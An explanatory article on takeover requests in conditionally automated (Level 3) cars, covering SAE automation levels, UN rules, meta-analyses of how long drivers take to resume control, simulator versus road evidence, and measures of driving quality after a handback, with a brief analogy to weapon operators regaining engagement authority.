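# Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving and Their Lessons for Weapon Control

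## What a takeover request is and what follows it

A takeover request is a signal from a car's automated driving system that the driver must resume control. Such requests occur in conditionally automated driving, or Level 3, in which the system does all the driving within set conditions. The driver may look away from the road, to read or answer messages, but must take over when the request comes, often within seconds. SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, calls the signal a "request to intervene". UN vehicle regulators use "transition demand" for the whole procedure of moving the driving task from the system to the human. A handback is a return of control that the system starts.

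In some weapon systems, as in conditionally automated cars, a machine that has been making the decisions hands them back to a person who has not been following the situation. A driver takes back steering and braking, while a weapon operator may take back engagement authority (the power to decide that a weapon fires at a target). Both have to work out what is going on before time runs out.

### Levels 2, 3 and 4

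Carmakers and regulators classify driving automation using the six levels in SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). A level applies to whichever feature is running, so one car can be at Level 3 in a motorway jam and at Level 2 ten minutes later. It also describes the role that the design gives to the person, regardless of what that person actually does, so someone who watches a film while a Level 2 system steers is still the driver and is driving negligently.

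The scale depends on a definition of driving. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021), the international version of the SAE document, divides the "dynamic driving task" into steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights, horn and indicators. The task does not include choosing the destination and the route. It also does not include the fallback, which is what somebody does when the system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle.

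At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed but recognises only some hazards, so the driver must watch the road throughout and intervene at once when something goes wrong. This applies even when the driver's hands are off the wheel. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes a growing class of "Level 2+" cars that allow hands-free motorway driving while the driver remains responsible and the car monitors the driver constantly. Almost every assisted-driving system now on sale is at Level 2, including Tesla's Full Self-Driving, according to the Reuters report in TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026).

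At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task, including watching the road. The person in the driver's seat is what SAE calls a "fallback-ready user", who need not supervise but must stay receptive to a request to take over. At Level 4 the system performs the fallback as well. A Level 4 motorway feature may alert the person in the driver's seat shortly before the exit, but if nobody reacts it brings the car to a safe stop by itself, so the person is in effect a passenger. A UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems in June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

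| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | System | System | System |
| Watching the road | Driver | System | System |
| Acting at the system's limit | Driver, at once | Driver, after a request | System |
| Person in the driver's seat | Must supervise | May look away, must be able to answer | May ignore the request |

SAE has never specified in seconds how long a Level 3 driver has to take over. An early one-page summary, SAE International's *automated driving*, required only that the driver respond "promptly". The level definitions in SAE International's *J3016 201806* (2018) require the system to issue its request "within sufficient time for a typical person to respond appropriately". By 2021 ISO and SAE International had added that a Level 3 system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. Designers still have to find out how much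 time a typical person needs and decide what to do about slower drivers.

The line between Level 3 and Level 4 is also less sharp than it looks in the table. A Level 3 system may be able to pull over by itself, but only where there is an empty hard shoulder. ISO and SAE International still classify such a system as Level 3, because it cannot guarantee a safe stop everywhere it operates. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers Automated Lane Keeping Systems for motorways, requires a car whose driver does not respond to carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually slowing to a stop. A Level 3 car approved under this regulation therefore has its own fallback, but it can be a poor one, since a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard. The UK Department for Transport's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2020) gave this hazard as the reason drivers must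 respond, because the department wanted stops in lane to be few and short.

### Why the system has to hand back

Every Level 3 system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its maker built it to drive. UN Regulation No. 157 limits the systems it covers to roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, and to speeds of up to 130 km/h. The original text set the limit at 60 km/h. Most journeys begin and end outside such a domain, and at Level 3 the person in the driver's seat has to drive those parts.

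The regulation distinguishes planned events from unplanned ones. A planned event is one the system can foresee when the driver switches it on, such as the motorway exit on the chosen route. For such an event, the designer can have the system issue the request as early as seems useful.

Unplanned events, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching ambulance or a load falling from a lorry, are very likely to happen sooner or later, but nobody can predict where. The system must issue the request as soon as it detects the event, so the range of its sensors limits the warning time. If the sensors recognise missing lane markings from 200 metres away, the driver gets 12 seconds of warning at 60 km/h but only five and a half at 130 km/h. The domain can also end because conditions improve. ISO and SAE International give the example of a feature for dense traffic, which has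 to hand back control when the jam clears.

Failures also cause requests. If one radar sensor breaks, the system can no longer detect objects ahead reliably, so it issues a request and keeps driving at reduced speed for several seconds. Drivers notice some failures before any request. They can feel a burst tyre in the car's handling, for example, and at Level 3 they have to respond to such an obvious fault without waiting for a signal. Researchers therefore sometimes start timing at the critical event itself. The driver can also trigger a request, for instance by unbuckling the seat belt or leaving the seat.

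### One handback, step by step

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, sets out the usual order of events. For example, a car is driving itself in a motorway lane, with roadworks ahead that its sensors have not yet detected. The driver is watching a video on the car's screen, which is a non-driving task, the term for anything drivers do while the system drives. The driver is out of the loop, neither controlling the car nor following what it is doing. In particular, the driver lacks situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the car, what it means and what will happen next.

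The sensors then find lane markings that the system cannot follow, and the system issues the request. Under the UN rules, the video stops at the same instant, and the driver gets a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration. The car keeps driving itself and may slow down, but it normally does not stop yet.

The driver then looks up and reaches for the wheel, in movements that overlap. Liang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed between situations, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. The driver also has to find out which lane is open and whether a lorry is alongside, and decide whether to brake or steer. The time this takes varies more, depending on the traffic and the driver.

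After the decision, the driver makes the first deliberate input. Experimenters commonly count an input as deliberate if it turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10% of its travel, since a smaller steering movement could just be a hand settling on the wheel. The driver then still has to bring the car to a suitable speed and a steady position in a lane, and can overcorrect by steering in haste.

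A driver can end automated driving by steering, braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel, or by pressing the off switch. The Department for Transport explains that during a transition demand, the driver need only hold the wheel while the car's sensors confirm, from gaze direction or head movement, that the driver is attentive. The system may therefore release control before the driver has made any deliberate input. A camera can confirm that the driver is facing the road, but not that the driver has understood a hazard such as roadworks.

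If the driver does nothing, the warning intensifies within four seconds of starting. The minimum risk manoeuvre starts at least ten seconds after the warning began, or immediately if there is a severe failure. The hazard lights come on and the car brakes gently to a standstill in its lane. Newer systems that can change lanes preferably stop somewhere safer. The driver can still take over while the car is braking. Once it has stopped, the system switches itself off and the hazard lights stay on.

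### Time budget, takeover time and takeover buffer

Three terms divide up this timeline. The time budget is the time from the request to the point where the system can no longer cope, in the example the start of the roadworks. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. The part of the budget that is left after that is the takeover buffer, and Liang and colleagues write the relation as a sum:

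Time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

With a time budget of ten seconds and a takeover time of three, a little above the reported average for published studies, the driver has a buffer of seven seconds to brake, change lanes and settle. A driver who needs eleven seconds has no buffer, and the car reaches the roadworks with nobody in deliberate control unless it has already stopped or slowed.

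Takeover time is the least consistently defined of the three terms. Some researchers measure it to the moment the driver's hands touch the wheel or the driver presses a button to resume manual driving, others to the first conscious input. Liang and colleagues used the first conscious input and excluded studies that used another definition. Anyone comparing two published takeover times should check the definitions first, because touching the wheel normally comes earlier and gives a shorter time for the same driver.

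Experimenters measure the buffer afterwards as the seconds that remained, but a designer has to set it in advance. The designer adds it to the predicted time this driver will take, and it has to be large enough to cover the error in that prediction.

The budget is based on the car holding its speed and lane after the request. If the system slows down, the driver gets more time than calculated. The budget is also different from the ten seconds in the UN rules, which set the earliest moment for the automatic stop in ordinary cases. Roadworks may come into view only eight seconds ahead, and the car must then deal with them itself until the driver responds. The regulation therefore requires the system to be able to stop before reaching a blockage in its lane at any speed at which it operates.

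### From seconds to metres

At 60 km/h a car covers 16.7 metres each second, or about 167 metres in ten seconds. At 130 km/h it covers 36.1 metres each second, or about 361 metres in ten. During the three-second takeover in the example, the car travels 50 metres at the lower speed and 108 at the higher one before the driver has changed its path.

As a rule of thumb, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, says that a Level 3 car that reaches its limits must keep driving for the length of a football pitch, "at least 6 seconds" and probably much longer (quoted in Ta Nea, *«Κενό γράμμα» η υπόσχεση για αυτοκίνητα χωρίς οδηγό έως το 2028*, 2026). At 60 km/h a car covers 100 metres in six seconds, so the comparison holds at traffic-jam speeds. At 130 km/h it covers 217 metres, more than two pitches.

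A car that stops automatically travels a further *v*²/2*a* metres if it brakes steadily from speed *v* at deceleration *a*. At 4 m/s², the most that the UN rules normally allow for the minimum risk manoeuvre, this is 35 metres from 60 km/h and 163 metres from 130 km/h. For a planned event, the rules require a request early enough that the car would stop before the event even if the driver never responded. If the car holds its speed for the full ten seconds and then brakes at that rate, it needs about 200 metres at 60 km/h and 524 metres at 130 km/h. At the higher speed, the request for a motorway exit therefore has to come more than half a kilometre before the exit.

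## Measuring how long drivers take to resume control

The international standard ISO 21959:2020, as Liang and colleagues summarise it, defines takeover time as the time from the start of the takeover request to the start of manual driving. Researchers accept that wording but disagree about when manual driving starts.

### Starting and stopping the clock

Two laboratories can record different takeover times for the same movement because they end the measurement at different points. Some researchers end it when the driver's hands are on the wheel or the driver presses a button, and others at the first deliberate input. The usual thresholds for a deliberate input, 2 degrees of steering or 10% of brake pedal travel, follow a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues. Some teams instead accept any touch of the pedals or wheel, and others have used a steering acceleration above 5 degrees per second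 squared.

The choice of when to stop the clock also affects what a study can find. The time drivers need to get physically ready hardly varies, so an experimenter who stops timing when the driver's hands reach the wheel will tend to find that the situation makes little difference.

It can also be unclear when to start timing. In one simulator experiment, the obstacle came into view three seconds before the takeover request, so drivers could take over before hearing the request. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis that statistically pooled earlier studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) excluded such experiments because nobody can tell whether the drivers responded to the obstacle or the request. They measured the time from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

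Drivers who never respond have no takeover time, and experimenters have sometimes left them out of the average. Zhang and colleagues warn that this makes the average too short. A table of takeover times is therefore incomplete without the number of drivers who did not take over.

### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues searched the literature up to December 2018 and found 129 studies that met their criteria, with 520 mean takeover times from 4,556 participants. Nearly all the experiments took place in driving simulators, and five used a real car.

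The 520 mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The extremes come from very different tasks. In one study, drivers only had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. The longest mean came from an experiment in which the request was a 60-second countdown, and drivers took over about a third of the way through.

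Zhang and colleagues weighted each mean equally in the 2.72-second average, whether it came from 20 people or 100, so that a few large studies wouldn't dominate the result. For the ten studies that reported only a median, they estimated the mean by multiplying the median by 1.123, a factor they took from the 14 studies that reported both. The means are higher than the medians because a few slow drivers pull the average up.

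They then analysed the data with three methods that have different weaknesses.

The within-study analysis compares pairs of conditions inside the same experiment, such as the same simulator and road with and without a phone in the driver's hand. Because only one thing changes, a difference in takeover time is evidence that the change caused it. But each comparison draws on only a handful of studies.

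The between-study analysis correlates 18 features of the experiments, such as the participants' average age or the type of request, with all the mean takeover times. It uses far more data, but the features tend to occur together. For example, studies of older people more often used expensive simulators, so a correlation between age and takeover time may be partly due to the equipment.

The third method, a linear mixed-effects model, estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed and accounts for similarity among times from the same study.

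The within-study analysis gave these differences:

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | 6 to 17 |
| Task on a handheld device | +1.33 s | 6 to 17 |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | 6 to 17 |
| A request instead of none | −0.58 s | 6 to 17 |
| Visual task with free hands, instead of no task | +0.29 s | 6 to 17 |
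| Sound instead of a visual-only request | −1.41 s | 4 or 5 |
| Vibration instead of a visual-only request | −1.41 s | 4 or 5 |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of staying alert | +1.19 s | 4 or 5 |
| Request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | 4 or 5 |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s | 4 or 5 |

The last five rows have the weakest evidence. The significance test that Zhang and colleagues used cannot give a significant result with fewer than six studies, however consistent they are. The figure for closed eyes is plausible and important for cars whose drivers may doze off, but it needs more experiments before anyone bases a warning time on it.

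The mixed-effects model also gives a smaller estimate of the benefit of adding a sound, about half a second versus 1.41 seconds in the direct comparisons. A designer can be confident that drivers respond slowly to a purely visual request, but much less confident about how slowly.

The model works with the natural logarithm of the mean takeover time. Without its error terms and its corrections for missing data, it reads:

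ln(mean takeover time) = 1.062 + 0.285 (Level 3 or higher) − 0.213 (sound) − 0.180 (vibration) + 0.098 (visual task) + 0.231 (handheld device) − 0.466 (high urgency) or − 0.219 (medium urgency) + 0.182 (other road users to consider)

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. High urgency means a collision risk within eight seconds or an instruction to react as fast as possible. For a Level 3 driver who is watching a fixed screen and hears an urgent request on an otherwise empty road, the terms add up to 0.766, which corresponds to 2.15 seconds.

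Because the scale is logarithmic, the effects multiply. A handheld device lengthens the time by a factor of 1.26, a request without urgency by 1.59 and surrounding traffic by 1.20. If all three apply at once, 2.15 seconds becomes about 5.2 seconds. The model can produce this figure even if no experiment has tested that combination, so its accuracy depends on the assumption that the effects simply multiply.

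The model also leaves much of the variation unexplained, more than three times as much between studies as within them. Zhang and colleagues suggest driving speed, the loudness of the request and the driver's fatigue as possible causes, since few papers reported them. Their data are publicly available through *Supplementary data for the article* (Zhang, de Winter and Varotto, 2019), so a designer can pick out the experiments closest to a particular car.

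Age had no consistent effect on how quickly drivers resumed control in the six studies that compared age groups directly. Most of these studies compared people in their twenties or thirties with people around 60 or 70. Older drivers react more slowly in simple laboratory tests, but Zhang and colleagues think they may compensate by driving more cautiously, getting less absorbed in other tasks or taking over promptly even when there is no need. None of the groups had an average age above 71, so the finding does not extend to drivers in their eighties.

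Practice shortens takeover times by one second, which makes the published averages harder to apply. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first that day. The owner of a Level 3 car might get a first unplanned request after weeks of uneventful motorway driving, and an average from repeated trials will probably underestimate how long that driver takes to resume control.

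### Phones, films and newspapers

Handheld devices slow drivers in all three analyses. In Zhang's own experiments, drivers took longer to move their arms from the task to the controls than to notice and understand the request, especially if their arms had far to go. This may explain the delay, since someone holding a phone has to put it down before steering. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if the system can issue urgent requests, and that a mounted display might be safer.

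Other properties of the task made less difference in their data. Looking at something slowed drivers slightly, but listening, thinking hard or using the hands showed no significant separate effect. These effects are hard to isolate because tasks that occupy the hands usually occupy the eyes too.

*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, sorts tasks by their combination of visual, auditory, motor and mental demands. Tasks that occupied the eyes and the mind lengthened takeover time, and tasks that also occupied the hands lengthened it more. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' findings on the phone, but gives more weight to mental load when it is combined with a visual demand. Most of the other factors tested as possible explanations for differences between experiments had no significant effect. The ranking of tasks is therefore fairly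 solid, but it is still unclear why the size of the effect varies between laboratories.

The ranking also has a practical limit. A takeover request in a Level 3 car interrupts whatever the driver is doing, and designers can restrict what the driver does on the car's own screen but not the use of a phone or newspaper.

### The average and the slow driver

Alongside the average of 2.72 seconds, Zhang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. This measures how much the 520 means differ across experiments, so it doesn't show that most drivers take between about 1.3 and 4.2 seconds. Each mean averages out the difference between its fastest and slowest participants.

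The spread between drivers within the experiment was also available for 397 of the means. The mean and the spread rose together, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Conditions that slow the average driver also spread drivers further apart, so the slowest drivers lose more time than the average driver does.

One experiment in a table compiled by Liang and colleagues gives an idea of the size of this. Older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average to answer a request that was not urgent, with a standard deviation between drivers of 1.84 seconds. Takeover times are skewed, with a long tail of slow responses, and a log-normal curve is a reasonable approximation to that shape. On that assumption:

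- two drivers in five take longer than the average;
- one driver in twenty takes longer than 7.8 seconds;
- one driver in a hundred takes longer than 10.3 seconds.

At the same ratio, each second added to the average takeover time adds about 1.8 seconds for the slowest one in twenty drivers. A handheld device that delays the average driver by 1.33 seconds would delay those slow drivers by about 2.4 seconds.

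The curve is least reliable for the slowest drivers, where safety depends on it, because a small experiment includes almost none of them. Zhang and colleagues say that accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver asleep at the wheel, and that their results cannot support general advice on how much warning is safe. Others have still used the average that way. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, a 2025 paper on tests with real cars, presents the average, 2.72 seconds, as what researchers generally consider the minimum time a driver needs to take over safely. A car that gave exactly that much warning would leave a large share of its drivers no time to act.

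### Drivers use the time they are given

In within-study comparisons, drivers with a longer time budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average to resume control. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing, as research on ordinary braking does, between how fast people can respond and how fast they have reason to. Drivers check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the controls when they have plenty of time, but not when there is a stationary car ahead. Across all the experiments, mean takeover time was 3.95 seconds at low urgency, 3.03 at medium and 2.25 at high.

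The main risk in interpreting takeover times is that a short time may only reflect an emergency the experimenter created. If drivers take 2.1 seconds in car A after a five-second warning and 2.9 seconds in car B after a seven-second warning, the difference does not show that car A has the better request or the more alert drivers.

Liang and colleagues list experiments in which a single team varied the budget. Six of them report a mean takeover time for each one:

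| Time budgets tested (s) | Mean takeover times (s) | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 | 120 |
| 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 | 110 |
| 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 | 97 |
| 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 | 72 |
| 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | 64 |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 60 |

Takeover time rose with the time budget in four of the six experiments. In the other two it hardly changed, and in the last experiment it fell again at 15 seconds. A seventh team tried budgets from 3 to 60 seconds, and their drivers took roughly 2 to 3 seconds throughout. So drivers do not simply use all the time available, and results differ widely between experiments around the average of 1.35 seconds. The correlations also obscure differences between experiments. For budgets that end at something other than a collision, such as the end of the motorway, the ordinary correlation with takeover time is 0.73 but the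 rank correlation is 0.31, which suggests that a few experiments with very long budgets produce most of the ordinary correlation.

Some of the link between time budget and takeover time is also an artefact. If the car reaches the obstacle after five seconds, nobody can record a takeover time of six. Drivers who would have needed six seconds crash or are left out of the average, so it covers only the faster drivers. A longer budget brings the slower drivers into the data, and the mean rises even if nobody behaves differently. Readers can seldom tell from published means how much of the rise comes from this effect and how much from drivers choosing to take longer.

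Urgency can also hide other effects. In the pooled data, drivers responded faster when they had to choose between braking and steering than when they only had to hold the lane on a straight road, which seems backwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because experimenters mostly set the difficult choices in urgent scenes.

Research on braking fits the idea that people do not have a fixed reaction time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) summarises earlier work on rear-end conflicts in real traffic, which found that when drivers started to brake depended on how fast the car ahead was growing in their view. A model with a constant delay described their braking less well. By the same logic, an experimenter who moves the obstacle closer will get a faster takeover from the same person.

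*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested non-urgent requests, made when there was no hazard, such as before a planned motorway exit. In a simulator, 26 people drove at 70 mph, sometimes reading a newspaper and sometimes monitoring the system. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. They were slower when they were reading, and their times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed 25 earlier studies, mostly of urgent requests, and found an average takeover time of 2.96 seconds.

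The slowest of these drivers may have been able to respond faster. With no obstacle ahead, it is sensible to finish reading a paragraph before taking over. The experiment therefore does not show how long a distracted driver needs in an emergency. It does show how long some people take to respond to a routine request when nothing in the car presses them, and a designer planning for motorway exits has to allow for that. University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' advice that designers should look at the whole range of times, not just the average.

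Drivers can take over quickly but drive badly. In some of the experiments with short time budgets, they braked or steered violently, and Zhang and colleagues warn against treating a low mean takeover time as a design target. Takeover times are comparable only if the time budget, instructions and hazard are the same, and they don't measure how well the person drove afterwards.

### From the simulator to the road

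Simulators are safe and repeatable, but drivers who feel no danger may not hurry, which would make simulator times too long. Practice and the omission of drivers who never respond shorten the measured times. The net effect cannot be predicted, so researchers have to measure it.

Simulator quality does not seem to affect measured takeover times much. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, the mean was 2.67 seconds in simple desktop simulators, 2.84 in mid-range ones, and 2.57 in a group that included both moving-platform simulators and real cars. That last group contained 40 simulator studies and only five with real cars, so its mean is weak evidence of how long drivers take on real roads.

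*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) directly compared takeovers on the road with takeovers in a simulator. On the road, 12 people drove a Tesla Model S on the M40 and M42 motorways in England while Autopilot controlled steering and speed. A tablet next to the instruments showed the takeover request while a voice read it out, and a safety driver sat in the passenger seat. In the simulator, 26 other people received the same kind of request. Both groups were told to take over only when they felt it was safe.

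| Takeover time (s) | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.97 | 1.21 |
| Median | 4.56 | 3.08 |
| Slowest | 25.75 | 15.41 |

The drivers on the motorway were about a second and a half faster than those in the simulator. Real traffic may have made them more attentive, but they had also taken extra training, which the insurers required, and had used driver assistance systems before, while the simulator drivers had no such experience.

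The two groups also had different controls for switching off the automation. The simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen in the centre of the dashboard, while the Tesla drivers could brake, turn the wheel or push a stalk next to their hand. Reaching for a touchscreen could account for a good part of the gap.

Eriksson and colleagues also found strong correlations between simulator and road times, and concluded that simulators have good *relative* validity, meaning that an effect has the same direction in both settings. *Absolute* validity would require it to have the same size as well. The correlation is weak support for their conclusion. They paired road drivers with simulator drivers of the same sex and similar age, then sorted the times from each setting from fastest to slowest and correlated the two lists. Any two sorted lists rise together, so a high correlation is close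 to guaranteed. It indicates that the two sets of times have a similarly shaped distribution, with many moderate values and a few very long ones, but not that a task which slows people in the simulator also slows them on the road.

The simulator half of the comparison is probably not new evidence either. It has the same number of participants (26), the same age range (20 to 52), and the same fastest and slowest times as Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, so the two papers should count as one simulator study with a road trial added.

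Companies testing prototypes have recorded many more takeovers. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019), in *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed records from field tests in California between 2014 and 2017. Liang and colleagues count 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers in that work, with the manufacturers' mean times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. The manufacturers with the quicker times must have supplied most of the cases, because weighting all four equally would give an average of at least 1.40 seconds.

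Liang and colleagues compare the 1.14 seconds from the Californian cars with the 2.72 seconds from the simulator studies and infer that real cars and simulators can give substantially different results. A simpler explanation is that the drivers differed. Those in the Californian cars were trained test drivers whose job was to watch the road and catch failures. Eriksson and colleagues mention that Google's professional test drivers responded in 0.84 seconds on average over 272 events. Most people in the simulators were amateurs, and in more than two thirds of the conditions they were busy with something else. The Californian figures show how fast an alert professional can respond, and they do not apply to a Level 3 customer who is reading.

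Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 ordinary drivers on real roads, using Level 2 systems, which the driver has to supervise. Takeover time is usually measured from the system's request, so these data cannot provide it, because most of the takeovers happened without one. The drivers stepped in because they saw something they did not like. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they had begun to act before the system switched off. According to Wang and Zhou, the existing on-road and test-track studies that do use requests are small and scripted.

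Measuring how long ordinary drivers take to resume control after an unexpected request, in a production Level 3 car in traffic, would settle the question. A search for such measurements from 2025 and 2026 found none, although carmakers may have unpublished ones.

The nearest published experiment is *Acceptance and Trust* (Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues, 2023). Thirty people with no experience of Level 3 used a Mercedes EQS with Drive Pilot, which drives itself in German motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, during commuting hours on the A60. The questionnaires covered trust, acceptance and ease of use, but not takeover times. Trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12 on a seven-point scale after the drive.

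In interviews afterwards, nine of the 30 drivers said they could not turn away from the road because they believed they had to monitor the system, though they expected this to change with practice. Some did not understand why the car had switched the system off or refused to switch it back on. If an experimenter timed drivers like these on their first day, many would respond to the request quickly because they had been watching the traffic all along. The same drivers could take much longer after six months of use.

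## Judging how well drivers drive after resuming control

A driver who touches the brake two seconds after a takeover request may then stop smoothly, swerve into the next lane without looking, or hit an obstacle. The takeover time is two seconds in each case. Researchers therefore also score the driving that follows, for example by how close the car came to a collision and how hard the driver braked.

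Designers also need to know why a driver scored poorly, because a driver who never saw the obstacle needs a different remedy from one who saw it and waited for the car to brake. Much of the theory comes from aviation and other automated work, where researchers first studied people who were out of the loop.

### Where the idea of the loop comes from

In engineering, a control loop is the cycle of sensing the state of a process, acting on it and sensing the result. One of the earliest mentions of a person "out of the loop" is in a 1972 patent by Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace, who described how a computer could direct aircraft without the air traffic controller. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, found the patent while looking for a definition that fits cars. They were a working group of researchers and carmakers from Europe,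 North America and Japan who initially disagreed about what the loop was.

In experiments around 1980, Wickens and Kessel found that pilots who had not been flying by hand were slower to notice a change in how the controls responded, and recovered less well, than pilots who had.

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied decisions instead of manual control. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to a problem, and then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people watch decisions being made instead of working them out.

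Onnasch and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern when they pooled 18 studies from aviation, process control and supervisory control. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) summarises their result. Routine work went better when the automation did more, but people were less aware of the situation and had more trouble recovering when something went wrong. These fields don't include driving, where people often have only a few seconds to respond.

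One proposed remedy is to automate less. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment that divided a control task between person and computer in several ways, on the idea that intermediate levels of automation would keep people involved. Level 2 driving resembles an intermediate level because the driver must still supervise. The test-track results from Victor's team, described below, are discouraging for that version of the remedy.

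### In, on and out of the loop

Merat and colleagues define the driver's state by whether the driver is physically controlling the car and whether they are monitoring the situation. Monitoring requires the driver to look at the road and understand what is happening, including what the automation is doing, and how the situation will develop.

| | Monitoring the situation | Not monitoring it |
|---|---|---|
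| Physically controlling the car | In the loop | Out of the loop |
| Not physically controlling the car | On the loop | Out of the loop |

They regard these states as levels on a continuum. For example, a system that steers but lets the driver feel forces through the wheel keeps the driver partly in the loop.

The top right cell matters most during a handback. A driver who has grabbed the wheel but does not yet know what is in the next lane has physical control but is still out of the loop. Takeover time cannot be used to distinguish this driver from one who has understood the scene.

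Level 3 automation takes the driver out of the loop by design. Merat and colleagues leave open whether the driver can return directly to the loop or must first monitor for a time without control, and they call for experiments to find out. They also acknowledge that there was no concrete evidence, when they wrote, for the common belief that more automation makes drivers less able to intervene.

Merat and colleagues suggest that researchers can assume a driver is out of the loop if the driver responds to an imminent collision later or less efficiently than in manual driving. But if a researcher then explains the late response by saying that the driver was out of the loop, the explanation is circular. The explanation needs separate evidence of what the driver was attending to, such as eye tracking. Merat and colleagues do recommend measuring monitoring as well as control.

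Even drivers who watch the road look at it differently when they are not steering. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* reports an experiment in which drivers looked further ahead and followed each point on the road for a shorter time when the car drove itself than when they steered. The paper suggests that steering helps people predict the car's path, and that without it they have to sample the road more often. If so, even an attentive driver has some adjusting to do after resuming control.

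### What researchers measure

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers on Level 3 takeovers and counted the measures in each. They had excluded another 21 papers because these contained no objective measure of driving quality. The main measures were:

| Measure | What it is meant to show | Papers |
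|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of lane position | How much the car wanders in its lane | 19 |
| Minimum time to collision | How close the car came to hitting something | 17 |
| Standard deviation of steering angle | How smoothly the driver steered | 11 |
| Steering reversals | How often the driver corrected the steering | 8 |
| Peak acceleration or braking | How abruptly the car changed speed | 7 |
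| Number of collisions | Whether the takeover failed outright | 7 |
| Peak sideways acceleration | How violently the car changed direction | 5 |
| Time of first look at a side mirror | How soon the driver checked the next lane | 3 |

As with takeover time, laboratories calculate these measures differently. Cao and colleagues found inconsistent definitions of time to collision, steering reversals and lane position, so a designer can seldom compare one car's score with a published score for another.

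Some measures suit only some takeovers. Time to collision can be measured only when there is an obstacle, so for takeovers without one, two of the research teams used the time until the car would cross a lane line. Lane position works well on a straight road, but a driver who changes lanes correctly moves far from the original lane centre, so the experimenter has to separate that movement from wandering.

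### Two measures, two verdicts

Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. This gives the time left before impact if nobody changes speed. Experimenters usually report the lowest value during the takeover and regard a higher minimum as safer.

This measure can conflict with peak braking. For example, two cars travel at 100 km/h, and each system issues a takeover request seven seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. Both drivers start to brake after two seconds, when the obstacle is 139 metres away and the time to collision is five seconds. One driver brakes hard, at 8 m/s², and stops 91 metres before the obstacle, while the other brakes gently, at 3 m/s², and stops 10 metres before it.

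With distance *d*, speed *v* and deceleration *a*, the time to collision changes at the rate *da*/*v*² − 1. For the hard braker, this rate starts at +0.44 and stays positive, so the time to collision only grows from its minimum of 5.0 seconds. For the gentle braker, the rate starts at −0.46, and the time to collision falls to 2.6 seconds before rising again.

The hard braker did almost twice as well on minimum time to collision, but the gentle braker did much better on peak braking and would have given a lorry close behind far more time to react. A count of collisions would rate them as equal, since both avoided the obstacle. Which driver did better depends on the traffic behind, which none of these three measures includes.

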